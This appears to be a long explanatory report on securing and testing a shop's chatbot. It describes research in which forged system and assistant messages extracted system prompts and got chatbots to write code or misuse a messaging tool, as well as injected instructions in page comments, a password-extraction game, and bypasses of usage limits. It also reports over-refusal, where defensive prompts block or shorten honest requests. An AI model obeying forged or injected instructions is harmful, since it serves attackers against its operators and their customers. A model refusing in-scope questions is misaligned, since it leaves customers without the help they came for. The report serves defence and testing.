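The eight plugins were on about 8,000 of the study's 10,417 websites. Not all of these sites were exposed in practice, since a check of 200 sites from the full list found a working chatbot on only 125.

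### What site owners tell their chatbots

Kaya and colleagues then used the flaw to read system prompts on live websites. They chose 300 sites at random from those using the most popular plugin. Asking the chatbot for its system prompt worked on 1% of them, a forged system message on 56%, and a forged assistant message on 55%. At least one of the methods worked on 219 sites, or 73%.

The researchers had no original prompts to compare these with, so they counted a reply as a success if it contained at least three sentences that read like a system prompt. A model could in principle have made those up. But 31% of the extracted prompts were exact copies of templates that the plugin company offered its customers, and 76% contained most of a template. A model is unlikely to have invented that text.

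Of the extracted prompts, 97% included an instruction to decline questions outside the chatbot's scope (an appendix to the paper gives 96%). So a chatbot on one of these sites that writes code for a visitor is departing from its instructions, even if the owner accepted a template without thinking about it. The figure covers only chatbots that used one plugin and whose prompts could be extracted, so it may not hold for companies that write their own prompts.

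### Forged roles against 11 models

Kaya and colleagues used their simulated water-bottle shop to measure how much a forged role helps an attacker. In one attack, they tried to make the shop's sales chatbot write a short Python program. In the other, they targeted a tool that posts notifications in Slack, a workplace messaging service. The chatbot was supposed to alert one channel when a customer mentioned certain topics, but they tried to make it post a link to a channel that the whole company reads.

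The researchers tried both attacks under three system prompts. The weakest, which they describe as having no strict limits on unrelated tasks, was based on a template found in 36% of the extracted prompts. The second, based on a template found in 33%, prohibited anything unrelated to the chatbot's role. The strictest also explicitly banned coding. They ran every combination ten times on each of 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the attack worked.

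| Attack and role of the attacker's message | Weakest prompt | Stricter prompt | Coding banned by name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, system role (OpenAI models only) | 98% | 62% | 24% |
| Coding, assistant role | 59% | 38% | 15% |
| Coding, user role | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Notification tool, system role (OpenAI models only) | 30% | 40% | 60% |
| Notification tool, assistant role | 48% | 67% | 71% |
| Notification tool, user role | 37% | 38% | 37% |

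The system role rows cover only the five OpenAI models, because the others accept only one system message. On those five, the coding attack never worked from the user role under any of the prompts, but its success rate was between 24% and 98% when it was sent as a forged system message.

In their discussion, the researchers write that about 20% of user-role coding attempts succeeded under the weakest prompt, but their table shows 11 successes in 110 runs, which is 10%. Ten of the 11 were on one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The other ten models produced code once in a combined 100 runs.

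The zeros in the user row don't show that a persistent user would fail. For each attack, the researchers wrote five versions, tried them on some of the models and kept the most effective one. Ten runs with one message show how consistently a model responds to that message, but a user whose first attempt fails will try another. The researchers say they weren't trying to develop new or advanced attacks, though they did test two other kinds of wording on a small scale. In those tests, forging also made the attacks more successful, by up to about three times.

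The experiment also didn't include a plain request for code. Every attempt from the user role included a false claim that the chatbot's job had changed, and models may have learned to distrust such claims. Claude 3.5 Haiku never wrote code in response to these messages, but it answered most plain out-of-scope questions in OffTopicEval, so a visitor who simply asked for the program might have been more likely to get it.

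All 11 models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about a chatbot that a shop installs now. But the flaw doesn't depend on the model's age. As long as the server accepts a visitor's text as if the developer wrote it, a newer model that follows its system prompt more closely could also be more likely to follow the forged part.

### Why stricter prompts did not protect the tool

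The stricter prompts reduced coding from every role but did not reduce misuse of the notification tool. They prohibited unrelated tasks, and sending notifications is one of the chatbot's tasks. The attacker only wanted to change the channel and the text. The tool's instructions covered those details and were the same under all three prompts.

Choosing another model would have made a much bigger difference. Under the weakest prompt, 40 of the 41 successful attacks from the user role were against the three Gemini models and Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the attack worked every time. A prompt that resisted one attack could also be paired with a model that was vulnerable to the other. Claude 3.5 Haiku never wrote code in response to attacks from the user role, but it always misused the tool under the weakest prompt.

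The researchers then had a language model add protective rules to the tool's instructions, such as using only the preconfigured channel. These few sentences cut the success rate by 40% to 75%, so they are worth including, but ordinary code could enforce the channel rule completely. If the shop's software sets the channel and the model can't choose another one, no message from a visitor can change it. The software can also accept only topics from the shop's own list, which leaves no place to put a link.

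### What the plugin makers changed

Kaya and colleagues reported the forged-history flaw to the makers of all eight plugins in October 2024, and four replied within three days. By December, the maker of the most popular plugin had moved the conversation history to its server. It also added stricter prompt templates that prohibit coding, which the researchers think was probably a response to abuse customers had reported.

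The second most popular plugin remained vulnerable. Its maker said some customers' setups depended on being able to modify messages, and only made the plugin log a warning when it detects a forgery. The remaining makers either did not reply or had not fixed the flaw by the time the paper came out. In April 2025, the seven unfixed plugins were on about 5,700 websites.

Ibrahim and colleagues had a similar experience with app developers. Many ignored their reports or thought the problem was unimportant, although 16 apps became more secure afterwards. One developer overlooked the researchers' email for several months and replied after an attack had cost the company money.

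### Keeping the history and the roles on the server

The shoe shop can close this route by having the browser send only the new message and a session identifier. The server looks up its own record of the conversation, adds the new message under the user role and sends the result to the model. It ignores any role label or earlier conversation in the browser's request. The identifier should be long and random, and the server should check that it belongs to the visitor who sent it. Otherwise, a stranger could continue someone else's chat.

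Kaya and colleagues suggest digital signatures as an alternative for plugins that keep the history in the browser. The server uses a secret key to compute a code for each genuine message. When the message comes back, the server recomputes the code and rejects the message if the two codes don't match. Someone without the key can't produce a valid code for an invented message. Signing messages one by one would still let a visitor leave out a refusal or rearrange the conversation, so the signature should cover the whole sequence. Storing the history on the server is simpler than signing it.

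A conversation history stored on the server is only as trustworthy as the database that holds it. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026) considers attackers who can write to that database or to the software between it and the model. Such attackers must first break in, whereas a user can change a history kept in the browser just by modifying a request.

Even a genuine conversation history can cause problems for the shop, because once the model has given one recipe, it is more likely to give another. Sending only the last few exchanges limits this effect and saves money.

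The server also has to label retrieved text correctly. In another experiment, Kaya and colleagues put a comment on a product page with instructions for the chatbot to search the web for a rival brand and show the results. When their software added the page's text to the system prompt, the attack worked in 28% to 41% of runs, depending on the prompt and on whether tags marked the text as data. When the software put the text under the tool role instead, the attack worked in 6% to 13% of runs. The researchers also built a program that locates customer comments on a page, so that the owner can leave them out of the chatbot's input. On 30 pages from ten shops, it found the right parts of the page with one false alarm, for about five cents a page.

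### Limits on use and spending

Even when the roles are correct, a user can still send a thousand requests for Python programs. The standard advice in OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* includes limiting the size of each input and the number of requests each user can make. The server should also set the maximum length of each reply.

Suppose the shoe shop accepts messages of up to 1,000 characters, or about 250 tokens, limits replies to 400 tokens and includes only the last four exchanges. With a system prompt of 1,000 tokens and no retrieved passages, the largest possible request contains

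1,000 + 4 × (250 + 400) + 250 = 3,850

input tokens. At the made-up prices used earlier, it costs about 1.2 cents including the reply. If each visitor can send 30 messages a day, a single visitor can cost the shop at most 35 cents a day. The coding tool in the earlier example cost $432.

These limits don't keep the chat on the subject of shoes. A 2,000-token Python program no longer fits into one reply, but a patient user can ask for it in five parts. The limits also inconvenience customers, because a reply that reaches the limit stops mid-sentence. A 200-token support answer fits easily, but a comparison of six boots might not.

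For the translation box, the server can set the reply limit based on the length of the source text. "Write me a poem about Lisbon" is a few tokens long, so a limit of 40 tokens would leave ample room for a French translation but very little for a poem. Unlike the length check on finished translations, this also saves the cost of generating the full poem. A user could add filler to the message to get a longer reply, but the limit on message length restricts how much they can add.

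A daily allowance per visitor works only if the server can recognise the visitor. Some of the apps that Ibrahim and colleagues studied gave every new guest an access token for a few free queries, and a program could request as many tokens as it liked. Others counted queries on the phone instead of on the server. The researchers' automated tool produced working scripts that bypassed the limits of 120 of the 2,950 apps, in many cases by requesting a new token whenever the old one ran out. The true number of vulnerable apps is probably higher, because the tool often failed to reach the chat screen.

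Requiring everyone to sign in would make new identities harder to get, although some freeloading projects already switch between several accounts. It would also turn away shoppers who just want to ask about a size. The shoe shop could give guests a small allowance and signed-in customers a larger one. It could also limit requests from each internet address, with the limit set high enough that people sharing an office's address can still use the chat.

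Because some programs will get past these limits, the shop also needs a limit on total spending. SecureLayer7's *What is a denial of wallet attack?* recommends setting a budget and monitoring for unusual consumption. At 100,000 ordinary exchanges a month, the shoe shop would spend about $14 a day, so it might set the limit at $30 a day. Software posing as 86 visitors, each using the full 35 cents, would reach that limit.

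If the chat then stops working, the shop has protected its money, but an attacker can easily shut down its customer support. Splitting the budget into hourly limits shortens the interruption. Until the next hour begins, the shop can also replace the chat with a menu of written answers on sizes, returns and deliveries, which needs no model.

### Permission checks in the order system

The order lookup needs a different kind of protection, because one short request can reveal a stranger's address. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* recommends that the systems behind the model check every request and decide whether to allow it. For the shop, that means having the order system check that the customer placed the order, instead of relying on a system prompt that tells the model to discuss orders only with the customers who placed them. Google gives app developers similar advice in Android Developers'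 *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*. Excessive agency remains a current risk, ranking third on OWASP's 2026 list, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

When the model sends a request for order 1182, the shop's code should attach the customer's identity from her login. The order system then returns the order only if it belongs to that customer. The identity must never come from the model's output, because a visitor could claim to be someone else and get the model to repeat the claim. A customer without an account can enter the order number and the email address used for the purchase, with a limited number of attempts.

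The check also has to cover every route to the data. Meta blamed its Instagram incident on a bug in a separate code path that failed to compare two email addresses properly. MITRE warns of this kind of omission and advises developers to manage trust in one place. For the shoe shop, that means putting the check inside the order system, so that it applies to the chat, the website and any tool the shop adds later.

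Refunds need stricter rules. The software can take the amount from the order record, send the money only to the original payment method, and pass refunds above a certain sum to an employee. The model can start a refund, but it can't set the amount or choose where the money goes.

Checking ownership doesn't help when the model does something that the customer is allowed to do but never wanted. Suppose a malicious product review makes the model cancel a signed-in customer's order. The order belongs to her, so the ownership check passes. The shop can prevent this by showing her the order details and a confirmation button, and cancelling only after she presses it. A typed "yes" in the chat would be weaker, because the model would have to interpret it and could misunderstand what she agreed to.

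### One request to the shoe shop

Suppose a program sends a request straight to the URL that the shoe shop's chat uses. The request contains an invented conversation in which a system message permits any task. The new message asks for a Python program and the delivery address on somebody else's order, number 1182.

| Stage | What the shop's software does |
|---|---|
| Session | Opens a guest session and counts the first of its 30 messages |
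| Length | Accepts the new message, which has 300 characters |
| History | Discards the invented conversation and loads its own record, which is empty |
| Role | Places the new message under the user role |
| Model | Sends the request with a reply limit of 400 tokens |
| Order lookup | Returns nothing if the model asks for order 1182, because the guest has not proved ownership |
| Spending | Adds the cost, less than one cent, to the hourly total |

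The program doesn't get the address, even if the model attempts to provide it. It may well get 400 tokens of Python, because none of these stages checks whether the request is about shoes. The correct roles remove the forged permission, which makes an answer less likely, but a plain request can still succeed. The limits on length, use and spending keep the cost of such answers low, and the permission check keeps them from exposing another customer's data.

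They don't protect the shop's reputation. A poem about how useless the shop is would fit into 400 tokens and pass every stage in the table. To prevent that, the shop still needs a model that keeps to its task, a filter or prewritten replies.

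## How do product teams test for this before release?

Before the shoe shop opens its chat to customers, it needs to know how often the chat does work it shouldn't and how often it turns away someone it should help. The shop can't get either rate from a published score for the model or from an afternoon of typing odd questions into the chat.

### Writing down the scope

The system prompt describes how the model should behave, but testers also need to know which replies count as correct. So the team lists requests the chat should answer, requests it should refuse, and borderline requests with the shop's decision on each.

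| Request | Decision | Acceptable reply |
|---|---|---|
| Where is order 1182? | Answer | The status, once the customer has proved the order is hers |
| Write me a Python program | Refuse | A polite refusal |
| Plan my marathon training | Refuse | A refusal, perhaps with an offer to help choose running shoes |
| Which shoes suit flat feet? | Borderline: answer | Product advice without a diagnosis |
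| How do I get red wine out of suede? | Borderline: answer | Brief care advice |
| Write a complaint to the courier who lost my parcel | Borderline: answer | A short letter, or an offer to contact the courier |
| Write a complaint to my landlord | Refuse | A polite refusal |

Two people who know the business, perhaps one from customer support and one from the legal team, then sort a larger sample of requests separately. If they disagree about a request, the scope is unclear and the model's answer can't fairly be counted as wrong. OffTopicEval, by Lei and colleagues, kept only in-scope questions that all three annotators agreed on. That gives the benchmark clear labels, but a shop that did the same would discard the requests it most needs to decide about.

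### Building the test sets

The best in-scope test questions are those customers have already asked by email, by phone or in the search field, with names and order numbers replaced. They are often misspelled, incomplete or angry, which invented questions usually aren't. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, warns that testing a conversational chatbot only with multiple-choice questions would not produce meaningful results. A new shop with no customer messages can have a language model write more questions from a small set of examples, though someone should check that they sound like customers.

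The public cases are a good guide to what people ask for in plain out-of-scope requests: code, recipes, poems, letters and homework. The testing tool Promptfoo can generate more of these requests. Promptfoo's *Off-Topic Plugin* gives the example of asking a shopping assistant for a function that calculates the Fibonacci sequence, which users also got from Amazon's chatbot.

The team then rewrites some of these requests to seem to be about shoes and others to claim special permission, and keeps the two groups separate. Requests for a forbidden discount go in another group, because a test that checks only the topic would pass them.

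Some tests should be whole conversations. In one, a customer asks nine ordinary questions and then asks for a poem. In another, the customer moves gradually from running shoes to training to a complete marathon plan, and no single message obviously changes the subject. In a third, the customer goes off topic and then comes back with a question about returns, which the model should answer.

If the chat works in six languages, it needs both in-scope and out-of-scope tests in all six, and a native speaker should check the translations.

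The translation box needs a different set of tests, because visitors may translate text on any subject. Most are questions, commands and notes that the model might act on instead of translating. The team has to run them in both directions for each pair of languages, since Google Translate's problem affected translation into English but not out of it.

For any feature, the team should set aside part of each group of test requests and not look at it while adjusting the prompt. Otherwise the prompt may fit those particular requests, and the final test result will look better than what customers get.

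### Running the tests

The tests should use the same model version, system prompt, documents, tools, filter thresholds and reply limit that the shop will release. Some should go through the page, where a tester can see whether streaming shows half a recipe before the filter stops it. Most can go directly to the server, which is faster and bypasses any protection that exists only in the browser. A few of these should contain things the page would never send, such as oversized messages and a forged conversation history.

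Each test needs a new session, because a model that has just answered one unrelated question is more likely to answer the next. The test software would soon reach the limit of 30 messages a day, so the team exempts it and tests the limit separately. The model's tools should connect to a copy of the order system filled with invented customers, so that a successful test doesn't cancel a real order.

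One run per request isn't enough, since the model picks tokens partly at random. IMDA recommends repeated runs, at least on a representative part of the test set, to see whether the results are stable. At the made-up prices used earlier, running a thousand single-message requests five times each would cost about $20 to $110, depending on how many get long answers.

IMDA also recommends testing an application's components, for example by switching one off. Suppose the shoe shop's chat refuses all 300 plain out-of-scope requests with its topic filter on, but only 210 with it off. The first result alone wouldn't show that the model answers three in ten of these requests when a user gets past the filter.

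### Grading the replies

Some replies to out-of-scope requests fall between a refusal and an answer. The pizza chatbot described earlier told a joke about a tomato and then returned to the order. Two testers could easily grade that reply differently unless the team has agreed on a rule.

| Grade | Reply to a request for a Python program |
|---|---|
| Refusal | Says that it can only help with shoes and orders |
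| Partial compliance | Explains briefly how the program would work, then returns to shoes |
| Full compliance | Writes the program, even if it then asks about shoe sizes |

Testing tools differ in what they count as a failure. Mend.io, a software security company, offers a probe called *Off Topic*, which checks whether the model responds to off-topic input with any content at all. The tomato joke would fail that test, and "Good luck with the marathon! Which shoes will you be wearing?" might too. A shop will probably want to count partial compliance separately, because a sentence of small talk does no harm and may please the customer.

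The simplest way to grade replies is to search them for certain phrases. *Gandalf the Red* detected refusals by looking for replies that began with words such as "sorry", "I apologize" or "I cannot". In a support chat, this rule would count "I'm sorry your parcel is late" as a refusal, and it would miss every refusal in Polish. Text matching works better when a request has a distinctive answer, as in the test by Zverev and colleagues that asked what a group of crows is called.

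A language model can judge replies that have no distinctive wording. It receives the written scope, the request and the reply, and assigns one of the three grades. IMDA notes that such judges handle open-ended text better than fixed rules do, but can be inconsistent from run to run and may rate longer replies higher. It advises having experts check a smaller sample. For the shoe shop, a person could read every reply the judge marked as a failure or borderline, and a hundred random replies it passed.

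That sample matters because a judge's errors can be as common as the failures it is looking for. Let *d* be the share of real failures the judge catches, *a* the share of good replies it wrongly marks as failures, and *o* the failure rate it reports. The true rate is then approximately

(*o* − *a*) ÷ (*d* − *a*).

If the judge marks 4% of replies as failures, catches 90% of real failures and wrongly marks 2% of good replies, the true failure rate is (0.04 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02), or about 2.3%. With the same judge, a chat that never failed would still appear to fail 2% of the time.

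### What the numbers can support

These results for the shoe shop are invented. The last column gives the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with each result, at 95% confidence.

| Test set | Tests | Wrong replies | Rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-scope questions | 300 | 6 refused | 2% | 4% |
| Plain out-of-scope requests | 300 | None answered | 0% | 1% |
| Disguised out-of-scope requests | 150 | 9 answered | 6% | 10% |
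| Long conversations | 60 | 3 went off topic | 5% | 12% |
| Borderline requests | 100 | 8 against the shop's decision | 8% | 14% |

The first row is as important as the others. If 95,000 of the shop's 100,000 monthly exchanges are in scope, a 2% refusal rate means 1,900 refused questions a month, and each additional percentage point adds 950. If the remaining 5,000 exchanges are all coding requests, the chat writes 50 programs for each percentage point of them it answers, at a total cost to the shop of about $1.10.

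The upper bound in the second row is the failure rate *p* at which 300 independent tests would have a 5% chance of showing no failures. Solving (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives approximately the same result. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. After 50 tests without a failure, the upper bound is still nearly 6%, and after 30 it is almost 10%, so the smaller sets are useful for finding obvious problems but can't show that failures are rare.

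If the true failure rate is 1%, the earlier formula for repeated attempts gives about a 63% chance of at least one failure in 100 independent attempts. IMDA seems to have overlooked this arithmetic in a footnote, which states that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts. With that many prompts, the chance of seeing at least one failure is also about 63%, and reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000.

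These calculations assume that the tests are independent and resemble what users will send. Running thirty requests ten times each doesn't produce 300 independent tests, because it covers only thirty wordings.

A user who deliberately looks for a way past the model's refusals breaks both assumptions. The 1% bound applies to the average over requests like those in the test set, but this user reads each refusal, changes the wording and moves towards whatever the team didn't test. The 63% figure holds only if the hundredth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first. If one wording in a hundred works every time, a user who finds it can succeed on every later attempt. To learn how well the chat resists such users, the team has to have some of them try to get past the refusals.

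### A game with 280,000 attacks

The security company Lakera has done this on a large scale. In its online game, Gandalf, players try to get a language model to reveal a secret password, and each level adds stronger defences. For the paper *Gandalf the Red*, Lakera's researchers ran a special version in October and November 2024, using three OpenAI models that are now old, and collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players. Players had to enter the right password to advance, so the game recorded which attacks had worked without needing a judge.

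The researchers randomly assigned each player a model and one of three settings: a general assistant, a chatbot meant to summarise whatever the player typed, or the wizards-only chatbot mentioned earlier. The table compares the general and wizard settings under a short defensive prompt and a long one. It shows the attacker failure rate, which is the share of sessions in which the player never got the password.

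| Model | Short prompt, general | Short prompt, wizards only | Long prompt, general | Long prompt, wizards only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 21% | 34% | 82% | 58% |
| GPT-4o mini | 38% | 73% | 88% | 63% |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 52% | 93% | 91% |

The researchers conclude that restricting a chatbot to a narrow subject generally improves security, and players got through fewer levels on average in the restricted "wizard" setting. The short prompt's results fit that conclusion, but with the long prompt, more players succeeded in the wizard setting. This may be because players had to beat the short prompt first. That prompt stopped more people in the wizard setting, so those who reached the long prompt were probably more skilled.

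For a shoe shop, the study's bigger limitation is that players succeeded only by getting the password. A player who got it in a story about wizards won, even though the wizard chatbot had stayed on topic, and getting a pasta recipe from the chatbot didn't count. The study therefore measures how well a topic restriction protects a secret, not how often the chatbot leaves its topic.

Its method of weighing security against usability is more widely useful. The researchers combine the attacker failure rate with the session completion rate, the share of honest users' sessions in which the defence blocks nothing:

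value = (1 − λ) × attacker failure rate + λ × session completion rate.

The developer chooses λ, between 0 and 1, according to how much honest users' convenience matters compared with stopping attackers.

To measure completion, the researchers used 1,000 ordinary chatbot prompts and 60 harmless ones that they wrote to look suspicious, such as a request to spell a phrase backwards for a treasure hunt. In the general setting with GPT-4o mini, the long prompt stopped 88% of attackers, and a combination of all the defences stopped all of them. With λ at 0.5 and the ordinary prompts, the combination scores 0.99 and the long prompt 0.94. With the suspicious-looking prompts, the combination blocks 32% of honest requests and scores 0.84, below the long prompt's 0.88. A product team that tests over-refusal only with ordinary prompts could therefore choose the wrong defence.

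Even the completion rate doesn't capture all the harm from the defensive prompts, which also shortened replies and changed their content when they didn't cause a refusal. The shop should therefore compare its chat's answers to in-scope questions with those from a version without the restrictions, and check whether customers still get the detail they need.

The researchers tried the honest prompts only in the general setting, so the study doesn't show how many legitimate questions about wizards the restricted chatbot refused. It may have refused quite a few, since an example in its long prompt teaches it to decline a question about how wizards compare to scientists.

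### A framework for regulated software

Companies in regulated fields usually have to run tests and document them. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) sorts the risks into six categories and assigns tests to each. One category covers harmful or out-of-scope advice, as when an assistant that should only explain clinical research software comments on a patient's treatment.

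The main test for this category is a "policy violation suite", a set of requests that the feature should refuse or redirect. Software checks the replies for refusal phrases and forbidden keywords, and testers add new requests as they discover them. Teams put the most important cases from all categories into a frozen regression suite, which they rerun after any change to the model, prompt templates or retrieval method, or after a major update to the documents.

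This is a sensible way to organise the work, but there is little evidence yet of how effective it is. Zhou derived it from earlier research, regulatory guidance and experience with one product, and acknowledges that nobody has evaluated it across several organisations. Zhou mentions a case study of that product in the abstract, but the paper gives only a few examples of failures, with no test results, and sets no thresholds. None of the six categories covers refusals of legitimate questions, although Zhou suggests monitoring refusal rates after release.

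### What the guides and tools test

Most guidance on testing language models focuses on attacks and harmful content, so ordinary requests for unrelated work get less attention. OWASP's *AI security testing* focuses on security red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* includes tests for prompt injection, indirect prompt injection and sensitive data leaks. A shoe shop's chatbot could do well on all three and still answer requests for recipes.

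NIST, the US standards agency, has published lessons from tests of agent hijacking, a form of indirect prompt injection. Its staff fixed bugs in an existing test framework and added new attacks. They concluded that public test frameworks need continual improvement, which is also true of a product team's own tests.

IMDA comes closer to the problem by listing out-of-domain topics as a separate test, but it places the test under hallucination and inaccuracy. The application should respond suitably and not invent an answer. This test catches a shoe shop's chatbot that makes up tax rules, but a chatbot that writes a correct Python program hasn't invented anything, so a team has to decide for itself that the program counts as a failure.

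OWASP lists Promptfoo, Microsoft's PyRIT and NVIDIA's garak among the open-source tools for red teaming generative AI. PyRIT and garak are mainly for finding security and safety failures, so the shoe shop would probably have to supply its own test cases involving recipes and landlord letters.

Promptfoo has two tests for this exposure. The off-topic test asks for unrelated work and checks whether the assistant refuses, redirects the user and keeps to its purpose. The hijacking test, described in Promptfoo's *Hijacking Plugin*, uses requests superficially related to the assistant's job and is meant especially for public services that people could use as a free general-purpose model. Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* lists 157 plugins, so a team that runs only a general security selection could easily leave these two out. Neither test measures over-refusal, so the shop still needs its own in-scope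 questions for that.

Automated tools can also hold conversations. LatticeFlow's *Red Team* describes an agent that devises its own strategies and uses several messages to draw an application away from its purpose. This resembles a persistent user more closely than a fixed list of prompts does, but NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026) notes that some of these strategies need many tokens before they become useful. A result of no failures from such a tool means little without the number of conversations and messages it used.

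### What companies report about their own tests

First-hand accounts of how companies test for off-topic use seem scarce. The closest thing to a survey is the *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) from the AI Verify Foundation, a Singapore organisation that promotes AI testing. It covers 17 real applications, only five of which were for users outside the company. The companies were most interested in accuracy and robustness, regulations specific to their use, and content safety. They rarely used ready-made test sets, except to test content safety in applications for outside users. Their experience suggests that a team should expect to write its own tests, though 17 volunteers can't show what most companies do.

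One participant, CAG, worked with the testing company Guardrails AI, which used simulated conversations and model judges. AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) lists off-topic responses among the failures this method was meant to find. It also claims that simulation covers more than any manual test set could. Simulation can produce more conversations, but they are useful only if the simulated customers behave like real ones. Singapore Airlines also let outsiders test its search assistant, and Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* presents the method as a template for testing similar assistants.

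### Deciding whether to release

The team should set its thresholds before it sees the results, so that it isn't tempted to accept 6% after the fact. IMDA gives no universal pass mark because the right level depends on the application. For the shoe shop, it depends on which tools and data the chat can access.

| Test result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The chat shows a customer's order to anyone else | No release until the order system blocks it |
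| The chat issues a refund or discount that the rules forbid | No release until the shop's code blocks it |
| The chat refuses more than 2% of in-scope questions | Adjust the prompt or filter and test again |
| The chat answers more than 5% of plain out-of-scope requests | Adjust and test again, unless spending limits make the cost acceptable |
| The chat answers some disguised requests | Release if the answers are harmless and the limits hold |

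For the first two rows, 300 tests without a failure would not be enough, because the true failure rate could still be about 1%, which is far too high a chance of revealing someone's address. The shop has to rely on the permission check in its code, which developers can inspect and test directly. The team should decide whether a threshold applies to the measured rate or to its upper bound. In the invented results, the chat refused 2% of in-scope questions, which just meets the limit, but the true rate could be 4%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 2%, the shop could accept only one refusal in 300.

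The next step is a limited release. Zhou suggests starting with a shadow deployment, in which the model runs alongside the existing process without anyone acting on its output. The shoe shop could have the chat draft answers to questions its employees are already handling, then compare the drafts with the employees' answers. It could then open the chat to 1% of visitors, then 10%, then everyone, as Lakera did with its trial version of Gandalf. Each step needs a stopping rule agreed in advance, such as a certain rate of refused questions or a single order shown to the wrong person.

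Real users will ask for things that nobody thought to test, so the shop needs a log. Each entry should include the message, the reply, any tool calls and filter decisions, and the versions of the model and prompt. Customers will type addresses and medical details into the chat, so the shop should limit who can read the log and how long it is kept. Someone should also regularly grade a random sample, because a customer who is happy with a marathon plan won't complain, even if the model shouldn't have written one. The team should add any new failure to the test set.

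The shop also needs a way to turn the chat off within minutes and show the menu of written answers instead. It should test this switch before release and make sure someone can use it at weekends. Fullpath's chief executive got the alert about the Chevrolet chatbot on a Sunday.

Passing the tests once is weak evidence that the feature will still work after a change. DPD blamed its chatbot's behaviour on an update the day before, and Ian Jacobs, the analyst at Opus Research, told CX Foundation that companies should keep testing with odd requests after launch. If the provider offers dated model versions, the shop can stay on one until it has tested the next. Zhou proposes matching the amount of testing to the change, with a full run for a new provider and perhaps only part of the suite for a minor edit to the prompt. Partial runs may be necessary when experts have to grade the replies. The shoe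 shop should run the whole set every time, because a full run costs only about as much as a pair of shoes and a small edit can have large effects, as it did on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in OffTopicEval.
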